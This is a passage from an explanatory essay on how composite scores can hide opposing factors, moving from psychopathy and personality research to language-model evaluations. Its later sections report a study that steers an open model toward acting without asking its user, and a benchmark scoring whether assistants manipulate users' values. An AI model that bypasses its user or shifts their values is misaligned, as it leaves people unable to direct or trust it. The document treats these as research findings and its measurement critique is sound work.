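The evidence looks stronger for the antisocial factor than for the interpersonal factor. *Further evaluation of the associations between psychopathic traits* tried to replicate the links with depression and post-traumatic stress in 732 people. Antisocial traits again went with more severe symptoms, but there was no evidence of a link for affective traits such as callousness. The prison data fit this pattern, since the interpersonal factor's raw coefficient for neuroticism was very close to zero. The total score's link with anxiety is therefore weak in some samples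 mainly because half of the score has little to do with anxiety, and only in others because the two halves have opposite associations with it. The evidence for opposing effects is more consistent in Costello and Lilienfeld's political example from the previous section.

### Weak totals that are only diluted

A related line of research shows what a mostly irrelevant half does to a total. Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, pooled studies of how strongly male offenders' bodies react to threat, for example by startling at a loud noise. The interpersonal factor correlated with these reactions at −0.22 (12 studies, 1,112 men), so men with higher scores reacted less. For the antisocial factor the correlation was −0.005 (nine studies, 801 men), with an interval from −0.10 to +0.09. The total came out at −0.05, which Kozhuharova and colleagues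 describe as non-significant. (They print its interval as −0.15 to −0.04, which would make it significant, so the upper limit is probably missing its plus sign.)

This is dilution, because the antisocial factor is unrelated to threat reactions on average and so cannot cancel the interpersonal factor's −0.22. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, as they did in the prison sample, their sum should correlate with threat reactions at about −0.13.

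The pooled total is weaker than that, but the difference could have causes other than opposing effects cancelling out. Some of the figures for the factors came from analyses that included other predictors, which can make a relation look stronger than the simple correlation. Three of the 12 studies also gave no usable figure for the antisocial factor. The two factors may still have opposing relations in individual studies. In one of them, with 45 offenders, the antisocial factor had a significant positive relation to the threat measure, while the interpersonal factor's relation was negative but not significant.

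*Dimensional Assessment of Psychopathy and Its Relationship with Physiological Responses* reports a result that looks more like cancellation. Among 30 juvenile offenders, total psychopathy scores did not correlate significantly with skin responses to unpleasant pictures, although each factor did. The sample is too small to settle much, especially when the argument rests on the factor correlations being significant and the total-score correlation not.

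A psychopathy total can also predict behaviour well. Voulgaris and colleagues had 160 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets walk around on a low wooden cross. In the headset, two arms of the cross rested on a cliff and the other two hung over an abyss. All six subscales of a short psychopathy questionnaire correlated positively with the time people spent over the abyss, at between 0.15 and 0.34. The total correlated at 0.30, nearly as high as the best subscale, fearlessness. The questionnaire is based on the same inventory that Sörman and colleagues translated. One difference is that the impulsivity subscale went with bolder behaviour on the cross, whereas impulsive and antisocial traits usually go with more anxiety when people describe themselves.

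### Agreeableness and self-monitoring

Ordinary personality traits can also combine opposing parts. Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five", the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. In *Compassionate Liberals and Polite Conservatives*, Hirsh, DeYoung and colleagues (2010) split it into compassion, or concern for other people's feelings, and politeness, which includes respect for authority and social rules. In two studies, compassion was associated with liberal and egalitarian views, and politeness with conservative and traditional ones.

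Compassionate people also tend to be polite, so treating agreeableness as a broad trait is reasonable. But someone who is very compassionate and not very polite can have the same total score as someone with the opposite profile, and based on these results, the two would probably vote differently. Researchers who used only the total could easily conclude that agreeableness is unrelated to politics.

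The dispute over *self-monitoring* has lasted much longer. Self-monitoring is the habit of watching how one comes across and adjusting one's behaviour to suit the people present. Mark Snyder published a 25-item scale for it in 1974. In 1980 Briggs, Cheek and Buss found three factors in the items: acting, extraversion and other-directedness (changing one's behaviour to please others). Extraverts tend to be confident, while other-directed people tend to be shy and have lower self-esteem. A confident person who likes to entertain can therefore get the same total score as an anxious person who conforms.

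Snyder and Gangestad replied in 1986 that the factors share a common dimension, which is what the scale was meant to measure, and they cut the scale to the 18 items they thought measured that dimension best. Briggs and Cheek answered in 1988 that the shorter scale still mixed performing in public with other-directedness. By then both sides had learned most of what they could from the correlations between items, and in 2000 Gangestad and Snyder turned to outside criteria instead. They reviewed the published studies and concluded that a wide range of behaviours varied with the scale's main dimension, with some important exceptions.

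Items can share a general dimension even if some of them relate to a particular outcome in opposite directions. If Gangestad and Snyder are right, the total score is a reasonable summary for many purposes, but it can still mislead somebody who is studying shyness.

### The case for narrower scales

Carver (1989) used self-monitoring as one of his examples in *How Should Multifaceted Personality Constructs Be Tested?* He argued that a single index can hide which part of a construct is responsible for a result. But he thought that testing the parts separately was not always enough, because some theories hold that the parts matter in combination. Hardiness, for example, is a trait that is supposed to help people cope with stress, and it consists of commitment, a sense of control and a liking for challenge. If hardiness protects only people who have all three, neither a sum nor three separate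 correlations will test the theory properly. A sum can give the same score to someone who is average on all three parts and someone who is high on two and low on the third. The direct test is to include the interaction between the parts in the analysis.

Smith, McCarthy and Zapolski (2009) argued in *On the value of homogeneous constructs for construct validation* that researchers can best test a theory with measures that each cover one homogeneous construct. Broader composites may be useful for describing people, but in their view a composite doesn't refer to any definable psychological process. They applied this argument to psychiatric diagnosis, where a single score or label often represents a disorder with several dimensions, and concluded that this practice may need to be abandoned for many disorders.

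The psychopathy results make it easy to see the appeal. If somebody reports that psychopathy correlates with anxiety at +0.21, it is hard to say what that is a fact *about*. It would be different with another mix of items, and it describes neither of the factors behind it. Still, the argument is about explanation. A prison service that wants to predict reoffending may not care whether its score refers to a single process, so long as it predicts. (Whether a sum can be legitimate simply because somebody has defined it that way is a separate question, for the next section.)

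Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk (2023), in *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales*, argue from standard formulas, without new data, that composites are often worse at prediction too. Suppose two items correlate with each other at 0.5. If their correlations with the criterion are 0.5 and 0.4, their sum correlates with it at 0.52, and a regression that uses them separately reaches 0.53, a gain too small to justify splitting the scale. If the correlations with the criterion are 0.5 and 0.1, the regression still reaches 0.53, but the sum reaches only 0.35. The sum then predicts worse than the stronger item alone, even though both items correlate positively with the criterion.

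Trafimow and colleagues also point out that choosing items to raise a scale's internal consistency, measured by alpha, may make the scale worse at predicting a criterion. Suppose five items each correlate with the criterion at 0.4. If the items correlate with one another at 0.1, alpha is only 0.36, but their sum correlates with the criterion at 0.76. If they correlate with one another at 0.9, alpha rises to 0.98, but the sum correlates with the criterion at only 0.42 because the items are nearly duplicates.

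This assumes that everything else is fixed, which isn't true of real items. Items often correlate weakly with one another because they are noisy, and a noisy item will usually correlate weakly with the criterion as well. The formulas behind the case for splitting assume that the researcher knows the true correlations, but in practice the regression weights have to be estimated. With a 21-item depression questionnaire and 60 patients, many of the 21 weights would be mostly noise, and a plain total might well predict better in the next 60 patients. Splitting a scale into two or three factors, as Hirsh and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem because there are fewer weights to estimate and each factor still averages over several items.

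## Deciding whether behaviours belong in one score

Splitting a scale into a few factors keeps most of the detail with few drawbacks, but a team still has to decide which behaviours go together. Factor analysis helps with that decision but can't settle it alone. The team first has to say what the score is for, and whether its items are effects of one trait or parts that add up to a total.

### What the score is for

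McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, accept the total on a depression questionnaire as a rough guide for a clinician at a first interview. They object when researchers use the same total to judge whether a treatment works, because a trial needs more precision and it can matter which symptoms changed.

Teams that test language models face a similar choice. If a company must pick one of two assistants, it has to weigh their behaviours against each other, and a total score with published weights at least makes that trade-off explicit. But a team that wants to know what an update changed doesn't need to make a trade-off, so it gains little from adding scores together and may miss changes that cancel out in the total.

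It helps to write down the contrast, the criterion (if there is one) and whether more or less of each behaviour counts as an improvement. If the team can't agree whether more pushback would be good or bad, it has no basis for choosing whether to add that behaviour to the total or subtract it.

### Effects of a trait or ingredients of a total

The items in a *reflective* measure are effects of one underlying trait, while the items in a *formative* measure together define the quantity being measured. Millimet and Paloyo (2026) give an example of each in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*. Financial literacy is reflective because it drives people's answers to questions about money. Household wealth is formative because it is made up of the things the household owns.

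Millimet and Paloyo use four contrasts from earlier marketing research to distinguish items that reflect one trait from items that add up to a total. The first is the direction of cause, which runs from trait to item or from item to total. The second is whether items are interchangeable. A literacy test loses little if it drops one question in twenty, but a list of assets that leaves out the house measures something else. Third, items that reflect one trait must correlate, whereas the values of a family's house and pension need not. Fourth, items that reflect one trait should share causes and consequences.

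That last contrast matters most for cancellation. If twenty test conversations all reflect one disposition, an update that strengthens it should raise all twenty scores. If some scores rise and others fall, that is evidence that the conversations don't all reflect the same disposition. In a formative measure, opposing movements are unsurprising, since a family can sell its car and pay off part of its mortgage in the same week.

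Many averages over benchmarks are formative, meaning that their components define the score and need not reflect a single trait. A safety score, for example, might combine refusing harmful requests, protecting private data and resisting hijacked instructions. The internal consistency of such a score, whether high or low, is not evidence for or against it. The team that builds the score has to justify which behaviours it includes and how it weights them.

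Some composite scores are defined by their formula, such as a poverty score whose weights are set by law. Millimet and Paloyo point out that such a score isn't an estimate of some hidden true value, so critics can only ask whether the quantity makes sense. A sum can therefore be legitimate by definition, but that doesn't make it an explanation of anything, and its components can still offset each other.

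The rest of the procedure tests a reflective reading, so a team with a formative measure can skip most of it.

### From 345,667 runs to 79 features

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, for example, collected 345,667 records of language models working on tasks, all from public benchmarks. It dropped runs that were too short or could not be identified, then took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, type of task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). That left 27,803 runs by 80 models on 12 types of task.

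Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or executing. The frequency and order of these labels gave 211 features, and counts of different kinds of words in the agents' prose gave another 107. The researchers then subtracted the average effect of each task type and harness, so that a model would not appear to favour planning just because its tasks required it.

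They put the 318 features through three filters:

- Stability: if they split a model's runs on a task into random halves, the two halves had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7. This left 179 features.
- Consistency across tasks: models that scored high on one type of task had to score high on others too, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
- Discriminability: at least 10% of the variation had to lie between models, not between runs of the same model. This left 79.

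These filters work well for finding traits that distinguish one model from another, but less well for choosing items to detect a change. A behaviour that all 80 models shared would fail the last filter, even if the next update changed it greatly.

### What correlations across models can't show

The researchers calculated their correlations across models, using each model's average as one data point. Like alpha, these correlations don't show how two behaviours will change when a developer retrains one model, and one may increase while the other decreases.

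In the published scores, the "deliberate" factor correlates at about 0.6 across models with a factor the study calls "talkative", which measures whether a model writes in full sentences or in terse notes. Yet GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's programming version of GPT-5, scores 1.27 standard deviations higher than GPT-5 on deliberate and 0.74 lower on talkative. From GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, deliberate fell by 0.88 and talkative rose by 0.81. If the study had averaged the two factors into one score because they correlate, that score would have changed by less than 0.04 between those last two models.

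To find out whether behaviours *change* together, a team has to correlate changes in their scores, for example by testing many models before and after an update. Few teams have enough updates for this, so most will have to look at each factor separately every time.

### How many factors

Factor analysis describes many correlated features with a few factors. Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, which measures roughly how many features' worth of variance it accounts for. Random data also produce some large eigenvalues, especially when there are few cases. In *parallel analysis*, researchers therefore generate random datasets of the same size as their own and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from random data. The agent study used 500 random datasets and took the 95th percentile of their eigenvalues as the threshold. An older rule, which keeps every factor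 with an eigenvalue above 1, tends to keep too many.

The researchers analysed actions and language separately. Two factors, "planful" and "deliberate", together explain 78% of the variance in actions. A planful model states what it will do next at almost every step. Four factors, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", together explain 71% of the variance in language.

Parallel analysis shows how many dimensions stand out from noise, but not whether a dimension matters to users or is accurately named. In this study, a "responsible" model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, with plenty of *we*, *please* and *thanks*. An "energetic" model describes its own checking and occasionally says "Great". An "absolutist" model uses words such as *never* and *always*. A team that included the responsible factor in a safety score because of its name would mostly be rewarding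 polite wording.

### One factor, several, or a general factor as well

Once a team has a plausible number of factors, it can compare models of how the items are related. In a *one-factor* model, a single trait accounts for all the correlations between items. A *correlated-factor* model gives each group of items its own factor and lets the factors correlate. A *bifactor* model has one general factor that affects every item, plus a separate factor for each group that accounts for the correlations among its items that the general factor doesn't explain.

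McNeish and Wolf compared one-factor and two-factor models of 301 students' scores on six tests, three of verbal skill and three of speed at simple tasks such as counting dots. Alpha for all six tests was 0.72, which many researchers would accept, but the one-factor model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.81, where 0.95 or more counts as good, and its approximation error (RMSEA) was 0.20, where 0.06 or less counts as good. The model with two correlated factors fitted well, with values of 0.99 and 0.05.

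A model that fits well is compatible with the correlations, but other models may be too. Bifactor models need particular care because they usually have more free parameters, so they tend to fit well whether or not a general factor exists.

A more useful figure from a bifactor model is *hierarchical omega*, which estimates the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor. It is the square of the sum of the items' general loadings, divided by the variance of the total. (A loading is the strength of an item's link to a factor.) Take the forty-item scale from the section on arithmetic, with four factors of ten items each, where items correlate at 0.4 within a factor and at 0.12 across factors. The general loadings are then √0.12, or about 0.35, and

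hierarchical omega = (40 × √0.12)² / 328 = 192 / 328 = 0.59

In this scale's total score, 59% of the variance comes from what all the items share, 34% from the four separate factors and 7% from noise. Alpha is 0.90, so reading it as the share of the total that reflects one thing would overstate that share.

A high hierarchical omega means that differences in models' total scores mostly reflect something all the items share. Like a high alpha, it doesn't prevent opposing changes from cancelling out in the total. If the four factors correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.3, hierarchical omega would rise to 0.90, but the update in the earlier example, which moved every factor by about half a standard deviation, would change the total by only 0.05.

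The agent study does not settle whether a general factor exists. Its researchers rotated the factors in a way that keeps the factors within each analysis uncorrelated, so anything they share has to show up in the loadings. And it does seem to show up there. All 31 action features have the same sign on planful as on deliberate, and the share of an agent's behaviour that is planning loads at 0.78 on one and 0.53 on the other. A general factor for how much thinking a model displays would produce that pattern, but it would take a bifactor model to check. (The next section discusses a claim that agency in language models falls along a single axis.)

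### Leaving out tasks, and leaving out models

Factors that depend on one kind of task are a poor basis for a general score. The researchers therefore left out each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the whole procedure, including the filters, on the other 11. They compared the loadings using an index on which 1 means an identical pattern and 0.95 or more conventionally means the same factor. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, at 0.97 or higher. The language factors were less stable. Only six of the 12 repeats produced four factors, and the other repeats produced between three and six. The absolutist factor dropped to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks and did not appear without the dialogues.

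This is good evidence that the planful and deliberate factors don't depend on any single type of task, but every repeat used almost the same models and the same automatic labels. The labels are a weak point, because when a human labelled 56 of the steps, agreement with the automatic labels beyond chance was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Planful and deliberate rest mainly on the planning and reasoning labels. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes on every task, those mistakes could explain why the factors are stable.

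Eighty models is also a small sample, and its effective size is even smaller because many of the models are related. OpenAI and Anthropic made 32 of them, and successive models from one developer share data and training methods. Fifteen of the 18 OpenAI models score below average on the planful factor, so a correlation involving it may largely reflect a difference between OpenAI and everyone else. Parallel analysis doesn't account for related models, because its random datasets consist of unrelated cases.

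A few related models can change a result considerably. Removing six older models, three of which are versions of Meta's Llama 3, lowers the correlation between deliberate and talkative from 0.6 to about 0.3. The list of scores also appears to include Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by 3.04 standard deviations on the absolutist factor and by 0.3 to 0.7 on the others. If they are the same model, the smaller differences between models, including some among the Codex models, could be noise or leftover effects of task and harness.

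The analysis is worth repeating with one developer left out at a time. A factor that disappears when OpenAI's models are left out may still help distinguish them from others, but it's a doubtful basis for scoring a new developer's assistant.

### What an average of the six would conceal

The study found that newer models score higher on planful and lower on most of the other factors. The table gives each factor's correlation with release date and the scores of two successive Anthropic models, in standard deviations from the average model.

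| Factor | Correlation with release date | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | +0.42 | 0.19 | 1.98 | +1.79 |
| Deliberate | −0.24 | −0.74 | −1.07 | −0.33 |
| Talkative | −0.36 | −0.57 | 0.46 | +1.03 |
| Responsible | −0.68 | −0.01 | −1.30 | −1.29 |
| Energetic | −0.53 | 1.18 | −0.79 | −1.97 |
| Absolutist | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.96 | −0.45 |
| Average of the six | | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.20 |

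From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the six factors moved by a mean of 1.14 standard deviations, ignoring direction, while the average of the six scores moved by 0.20. Users would have noticed that the new model announced its plans far more often and had mostly stopped narrating its checks with little exclamations, but they could not have predicted either change from the average score.

Planful has risen with release date, and energetic has fallen. The two are almost uncorrelated across all the models, so their sum would correlate with release date at only about −0.08. An average of all six factors would decline with release date, because most of them do. That trend would be real, but a reader would not learn from it that planful rose.

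Similarly, planful models succeed at the tasks more often (a correlation of +0.38) and responsible ones less often (−0.31). The other four correlations are small, and an average of all six factors would correlate with success at roughly −0.07.

The researchers suspect that training for agentic work rewards terse, plan-driven behaviour over the conversational style of older models. That is plausible, but the mix of developers releasing models also changed, and the data aren't sufficient to separate the two effects.

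No team would publish this average, partly because the sign of a factor is arbitrary. The researchers could have scored "energetic" in reverse and called it "reserved", which would have changed the average. People also choose the signs in composites of named virtues such as helpfulness, although those composites look more natural.

### The dispute over sum scores

Since 2020, psychometricians have again been debating whether researchers should add up item scores. McNeish and Wolf reopened the debate by pointing out that a plain total ranks people exactly as a very restrictive one-factor model would, with the same loading and the same amount of error for every item. They conclude that a total is a statistical model, and that anyone who uses a total should show that the model fits.

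Two students in their six-test example show how equal totals can hide different abilities. Student A scored 5, 6 and 4 on the verbal tests and 3, 5 and 5 on the speed tests. Student B scored 2, 3 and 1 on the verbal tests and 5, 10 and 7 on the speed tests. Both total 28, but a one-factor model that lets the loadings differ between tests gives A a score of 1.43 and B a score of −0.88, in standard deviations.

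This is a strong argument against the total but a weak one for the factor score. The one-factor model fitted badly, and its loadings are about 0.8 for the verbal tests and about 0.2 for the speed tests, so its ability score is nearly all verbal. Separate verbal and speed subtotals are 15 and 13 for Student A and 6 and 22 for Student B, which shows that B is weak with words and very quick. McNeish and Wolf themselves found that, within each group of three tests, the plain total and the factor score shared 96% to 99% of their variance, so splitting the tests correctly mattered far more than weighting them.

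Widaman and Revelle defended the total in two replies, denying that adding up items assumes the restrictive model. If the items share one dimension, researchers may add them up, and unequal loadings affect only how they should estimate reliability. Totals are also easier to compare across studies because their weights stay the same, while factor scores get new weights from each sample. They do think factor scores might be preferable for high-stakes uses such as college admission tests, provided the norms come from very large samples.

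Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) added a mathematical argument in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*. Their argument assumes that a test has yes-or-no items, that one trait underlies them all, that the answers are otherwise unrelated, and that having more of the trait never makes a "yes" less likely. People with higher totals then have more of the trait on average, whatever the exact relation between trait and answer. They also argue that a total is ultimately justified by predicting things people care about, and that it can do so even if a one-factor model doesn't fit.

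McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies to much actual research. In one review he cites, only 4% of studies used yes-or-no items, though the ordering still holds approximately for graded answers. In another, only 9.5% of 1,409 published factor analyses concerned a single dimension, and the ordering breaks down quickly when there are several. He also worries that most researchers add up items without any checks because it is easy, and will take the theorem as permission to continue.

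Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom largely conceded this point in a rejoinder. They wrote that, in many cases, researchers should first show that a suitable model fits. They still think a total can be useful without that support. They also favour a total on practical grounds, because test takers can understand that every question counts equally but would reasonably object to weights that a statistical procedure worked out after they had answered.

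McNeish is more convincing about common practice, but his critics are more convincing about weights. The choice between totals and factor scores hardly matters when factors oppose each other, because a factor score from a one-factor model can hide the same movements as a total. The ordering theorem doesn't help when two traits diverge, because it assumes a single trait. If a total is justified by how well it predicts, that justification is most likely to fail when factors oppose each other.

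### Composites inside a regression

Economists often use a composite to explain another variable, or as a control. Suppose a researcher wants to know how users' trust depends on an assistant's boldness and its price. The researcher can't observe boldness directly, so uses a composite instead. Whatever part of boldness the composite misses stays in the error term. If bolder assistants also cost more, the estimated effect of price will include some of the effect of boldness, so it will be wrong even though the researcher measured price perfectly.

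Millimet and Paloyo prove what they call a near-impossibility theorem. No weighted sum of items can guarantee correct estimates of the effects of both a hidden trait and a second variable, even with unlimited data, and the trait's estimated effect can have the wrong sign. One exception is when the second variable is unrelated to the trait, as with a randomly assigned treatment.

They especially criticise *principal component analysis*, a popular way to derive the weights from the data. It uses the weighted sum with the largest variance, which may not be the most informative. In their example, two items measure the same trait, which has a variance of 1. The error variance is 0.5 for one item and 4 for the other. The best weights for estimating the trait are 0.62 and 0.08, but principal component analysis gives 0.26 and 0.97, so the noisier item gets the larger weight. Standardising the items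 first gives better weights of 0.58 and 0.32, in the items' original units.

The method is even less suitable for formative measures, because it weights ingredients by how they vary together rather than by how much they matter. On the refusal benchmarks in the first section, it would probably give a negative weight to answering harmless requests, producing the reversed score that measures strictness. Millimet and Paloyo advise researchers to state which kind of measure they intend and to show how their results change under other credible weights.

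### When a total is the right choice

A total is the natural choice when people need to know the sum itself. For example, a team can use the total number of tool calls an agent makes to help estimate its running costs.

A single score is also reasonable when the items reflect one trait and earlier updates of the same kind have moved them together. Correlations between the items can support the first condition, but only the record of past updates can support the second, and an update that uses a new training method may break the pattern.

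If the score is meant for prediction, the team can compare how well the total and the separate factor scores predict on cases that it did not use to set the weights. The total will often predict better when cases are few, as with the depression questionnaire in the previous section. If the separate scores clearly predict better, the total is discarding useful information.

Some decisions also require a single number, as when a buyer has to rank ten assistants. The team can still publish the factor scores next to the total, as long as each is reliable enough to report by itself (the section on testing and reporting explains how to judge this). A buyer who wants an assistant that pushes back can then compare the scores for that factor instead of the totals.

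## Scores for agency in language models

Boddy and Joseph divide a model's agency into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and they propose a separate control for each. An operator would set three sliders, each from −1 to 1, and software would adjust the model's internal activations until its readings matched the settings. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in charge of critical infrastructure should be low on rigidity and independence but high on persistence, so that it works reliably and still takes direction. A research assistant might need more independence.

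Averaging the three sliders would lose these distinctions. Suppose the infrastructure agent is at −0.5 for rigidity, −0.5 for independence and +1 for persistence. Its average is zero, the same as for an agent with every slider in the middle. An agent at +1 for independence and −0.5 for the other two also averages zero, but it would be unsuitable for running a power station because it goes ahead without checking and gives up when it meets an obstacle.

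Boddy and Joseph nevertheless propose legal ceilings on "agency levels" and higher insurance premiums for high-agency systems. Regulators would need either three ceilings, one for each part of agency, or a rule for combining the parts. The paper gives no such rule and reports no test of the sliders. Boddy and Joseph chose the three parts because they come up most often in the literature on agency, and they don't claim that three are enough. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites two other schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality), while Feng, McDonald and Zhang use five levels based on the user's role, which ranges from operator to observer.

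Boddy and Joseph also complain that benchmarks for agents mix agency with intelligence. A benchmark that counts completed tasks rewards a model both for reasoning well and for carrying on without help. If an update improves the reasoning but makes the model stop more often to check, the count may not change.

### Steering one model on five traits

The autonomy example in the first section comes from Jia Qing Yap's *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, which tried something close to these sliders on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The five traits were autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration (trying new approaches, widening the task and tolerating uncertainty) and deference (following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions).

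For each trait, Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, and recorded the model's activations on both. Yap passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into simpler features, and trained a linear probe on those features to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Yap then converted the probe's weights into a steering vector, a direction that can be added to the activations at any strength.

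Yap ran 50 scenarios in each of 36 conditions, 1,800 runs in all. The model had up to five turns to run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user. Without steering, 78% of its calls were questions to the user. The table gives average calls per scenario when Yap applied the autonomy vector throughout.

| Strength | Calls asking the user | Proactive calls | All calls | Scenarios with no calls |
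|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1.34 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 2.34 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 2.22 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Between no steering and strength 2, the comparison in the first section, the total hides about half of the rise in proactive calls. Between strengths 1 and 2 the cancellation is almost complete. Questions to the user fall by 1.34, proactive calls rise by 1.22, and the total changes by 0.12. Someone who logged only the total would take these for nearly the same agent, yet the first asks the user something in a typical scenario and the second hardly ever does. (The rise in questions at strength 1 could be chance, with p = 0.21. The drop at strength 2 is far too large for that.)

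Counting only proactive calls avoids this problem but mixes different kinds of action. Under the autonomy vector at strength 2, 48% of calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. Under the tool-use vector at strength 3, the model made 4.00 proactive calls per scenario, almost twice as many as under the autonomy vector, but 88% of all its calls were web searches. Few people would consider a model twice as autonomous because it searches the web more often.

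### When doing nothing counts as autonomy

Yap also used a simpler autonomy measure that scores a run 1 if the model never asked the user anything and 0 if it did. At strength 5 in the table, the model had collapsed and made no calls in any scenario, so every run scored 1 for autonomy.

At its best setting, the risk-calibration vector made the model ask the user less (d = −0.51) but did not increase proactive calls (d = 0.00), and 70% of scenarios had no calls at all. Yet when Yap compared the five vectors at strength 2, it raised the "did not ask" measure by 1.29 standard deviations, against 0.94 for the autonomy vector. The persistence vector also scored 1.29, even though it made runs shorter (d = −0.52), the opposite of its intended effect. Yap lists both the risk-calibration and persistence vectors as failures, but a team choosing a vector by this measure would pick one of them.

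The figures for the change in proactive calls under risk steering differ slightly, with +0.26 in the comparison at strength 2 and zero at best in the text. The +0.26 is not statistically significant, so neither figure shows a clear increase.

Scoring each run as "asked", "acted without asking" or "did neither" would remove most of the confusion, and it needs no new data.

The risk-calibration result also poses a problem for regulating agency with probes. The risk probe separated its prompts as well as the tool-use probe did (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and both read the same layer of the model, but only the tool-use vector made the model do more. A slider could therefore give an accurate reading of a behaviour and still fail to control it.

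### One axis or several?

Yap concludes that the five vectors mostly move the model along one "agency axis", from deferring to the user to acting independently. Every vector raised the autonomy measure and lowered the deference measure, whichever trait it was meant for, and no vector affected its own trait more than all the others. The vectors were almost unrelated as directions in the model's activations (the highest cosine similarity was 0.086), so the shared effect can't come from five copies of one vector. If Yap is right, opposing factors are a minor worry in this model, because a single score would capture most of the information. Yap compares the agency axis to the general factor that some psychologists extract from the Big Five.

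Part of this result is true by construction. A run scores 1 on the deference measure if the model asked the user anything and 0 if it didn't, which is the autonomy measure reversed. The two effects are therefore equal and opposite for every vector in the table, such as +0.94 and −0.94 for the autonomy vector and +0.68 and −0.68 for the tool-use vector. Yap acknowledges that the two columns contain one finding.

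Yap therefore relies on two other measures, the number of proactive calls and the share of calls that run code or write files. Both rose under all five vectors. But the rise in proactive calls was small and not significant under the persistence and risk-calibration vectors (0.25 and 0.26), the two that most reduced how often the model asked questions. If asking and acting were opposite ends of a single axis, these two vectors should have raised proactive calls the most. The five-turn limit also creates some trade-off between the two, because a turn spent on a question leaves fewer turns for anything else.

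Asking and acting also vary separately in the detailed results. When Yap applied the tool-use vector at strength 2 only while the model was reading its prompt, the model asked 0.02 questions and made 0.52 proactive calls per scenario. The autonomy vector at the same strength gave 0.12 questions and 2.10 calls. The model asked similarly few questions in both cases, but made about four times as many proactive calls with the autonomy vector.

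The first of these models made no calls in 84% of its scenarios, so a defender of the single axis could reasonably argue that the model is broken and that broken runs shouldn't count against a theory of behaviour. But to exclude those runs, an evaluator has to measure coherence as well as agency, which requires more than one number.

The deference vector raises a different doubt. Yap trained it to point towards more deference, but it made the model ask the user less. This result may fit the definition of deference, which is taking instructions literally, challenging nothing and keeping suggestions to oneself. An assistant that behaves this way may well do the task without asking anything. Deference in this sense and asking for help could easily be separate behaviours, in which case asking was the wrong measure of deference from the start.

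The paper leaves open whether the single axis is real or comes from its measures, and suggests scoring 15 narrower behaviours to find out. The evidence so far comes from one model, with 50 scenarios per condition. It supports the smaller claim that pushing this model in any of several directions tends to stop it from asking, though what the model does instead varies a lot. The six factors in the agent records from the previous section are another reason to doubt that one axis is enough.

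### Support for the user's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* measures the user's agency rather than the model's. For each of the six behaviours it tests, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and Sturgeon and colleagues kept 500 good ones on varied topics. o3 marks the tested model's reply to each message, deducting points according to a rubric for that behaviour. The average of the 500 marks is the model's score for that behaviour, out of 100, and the overall score is the average of the six.

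In the tests of encouraging learning, for example, the user asks the assistant to guide them towards an answer without giving it away. In the tests of avoiding value manipulation, the user has an odd but harmless value, such as a strong attachment to a colour or a number. The user must choose between an option that fits this value and one that most people would prefer, and the assistant should help without trying to change the value.

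The table averages the published scores of 25 models by developer.

| Behaviour | Anthropic (8 models) | OpenAI (8) | Google (4) | xAI (2) | Meta (3) | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 28.4 | 27.4 | 8.9 | 55.9 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 25.1 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| Correcting misinformation | 44.8 | 45.4 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 25.9 | 39.6 |
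| Deferring important decisions | 59.5 | 26.1 | 42.5 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| Encouraging learning | 37.3 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 28.0 | 33.5 |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 56.7 | 15.3 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 27.0 | 33.0 |
| Average of the six | 42.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 28.6 | 35.3 |

Anthropic's models have the highest overall average but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, 22 points behind the next developer. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of them on that behaviour, scores 34.9, which is higher than only one of the 17 models from other companies. Across all 25 models, the overall average correlates at −0.16 with avoiding value manipulation, even though that behaviour is one of the six included in the average. A buyer who cares about it would learn almost nothing about it from the overall score.

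OpenAI's and Google's models tie at 32.0, but their scores on a typical behaviour differ by 14 points. OpenAI's models ask more questions and correct more errors, while Google's are better at keeping their distance from users and leaving big decisions to them.

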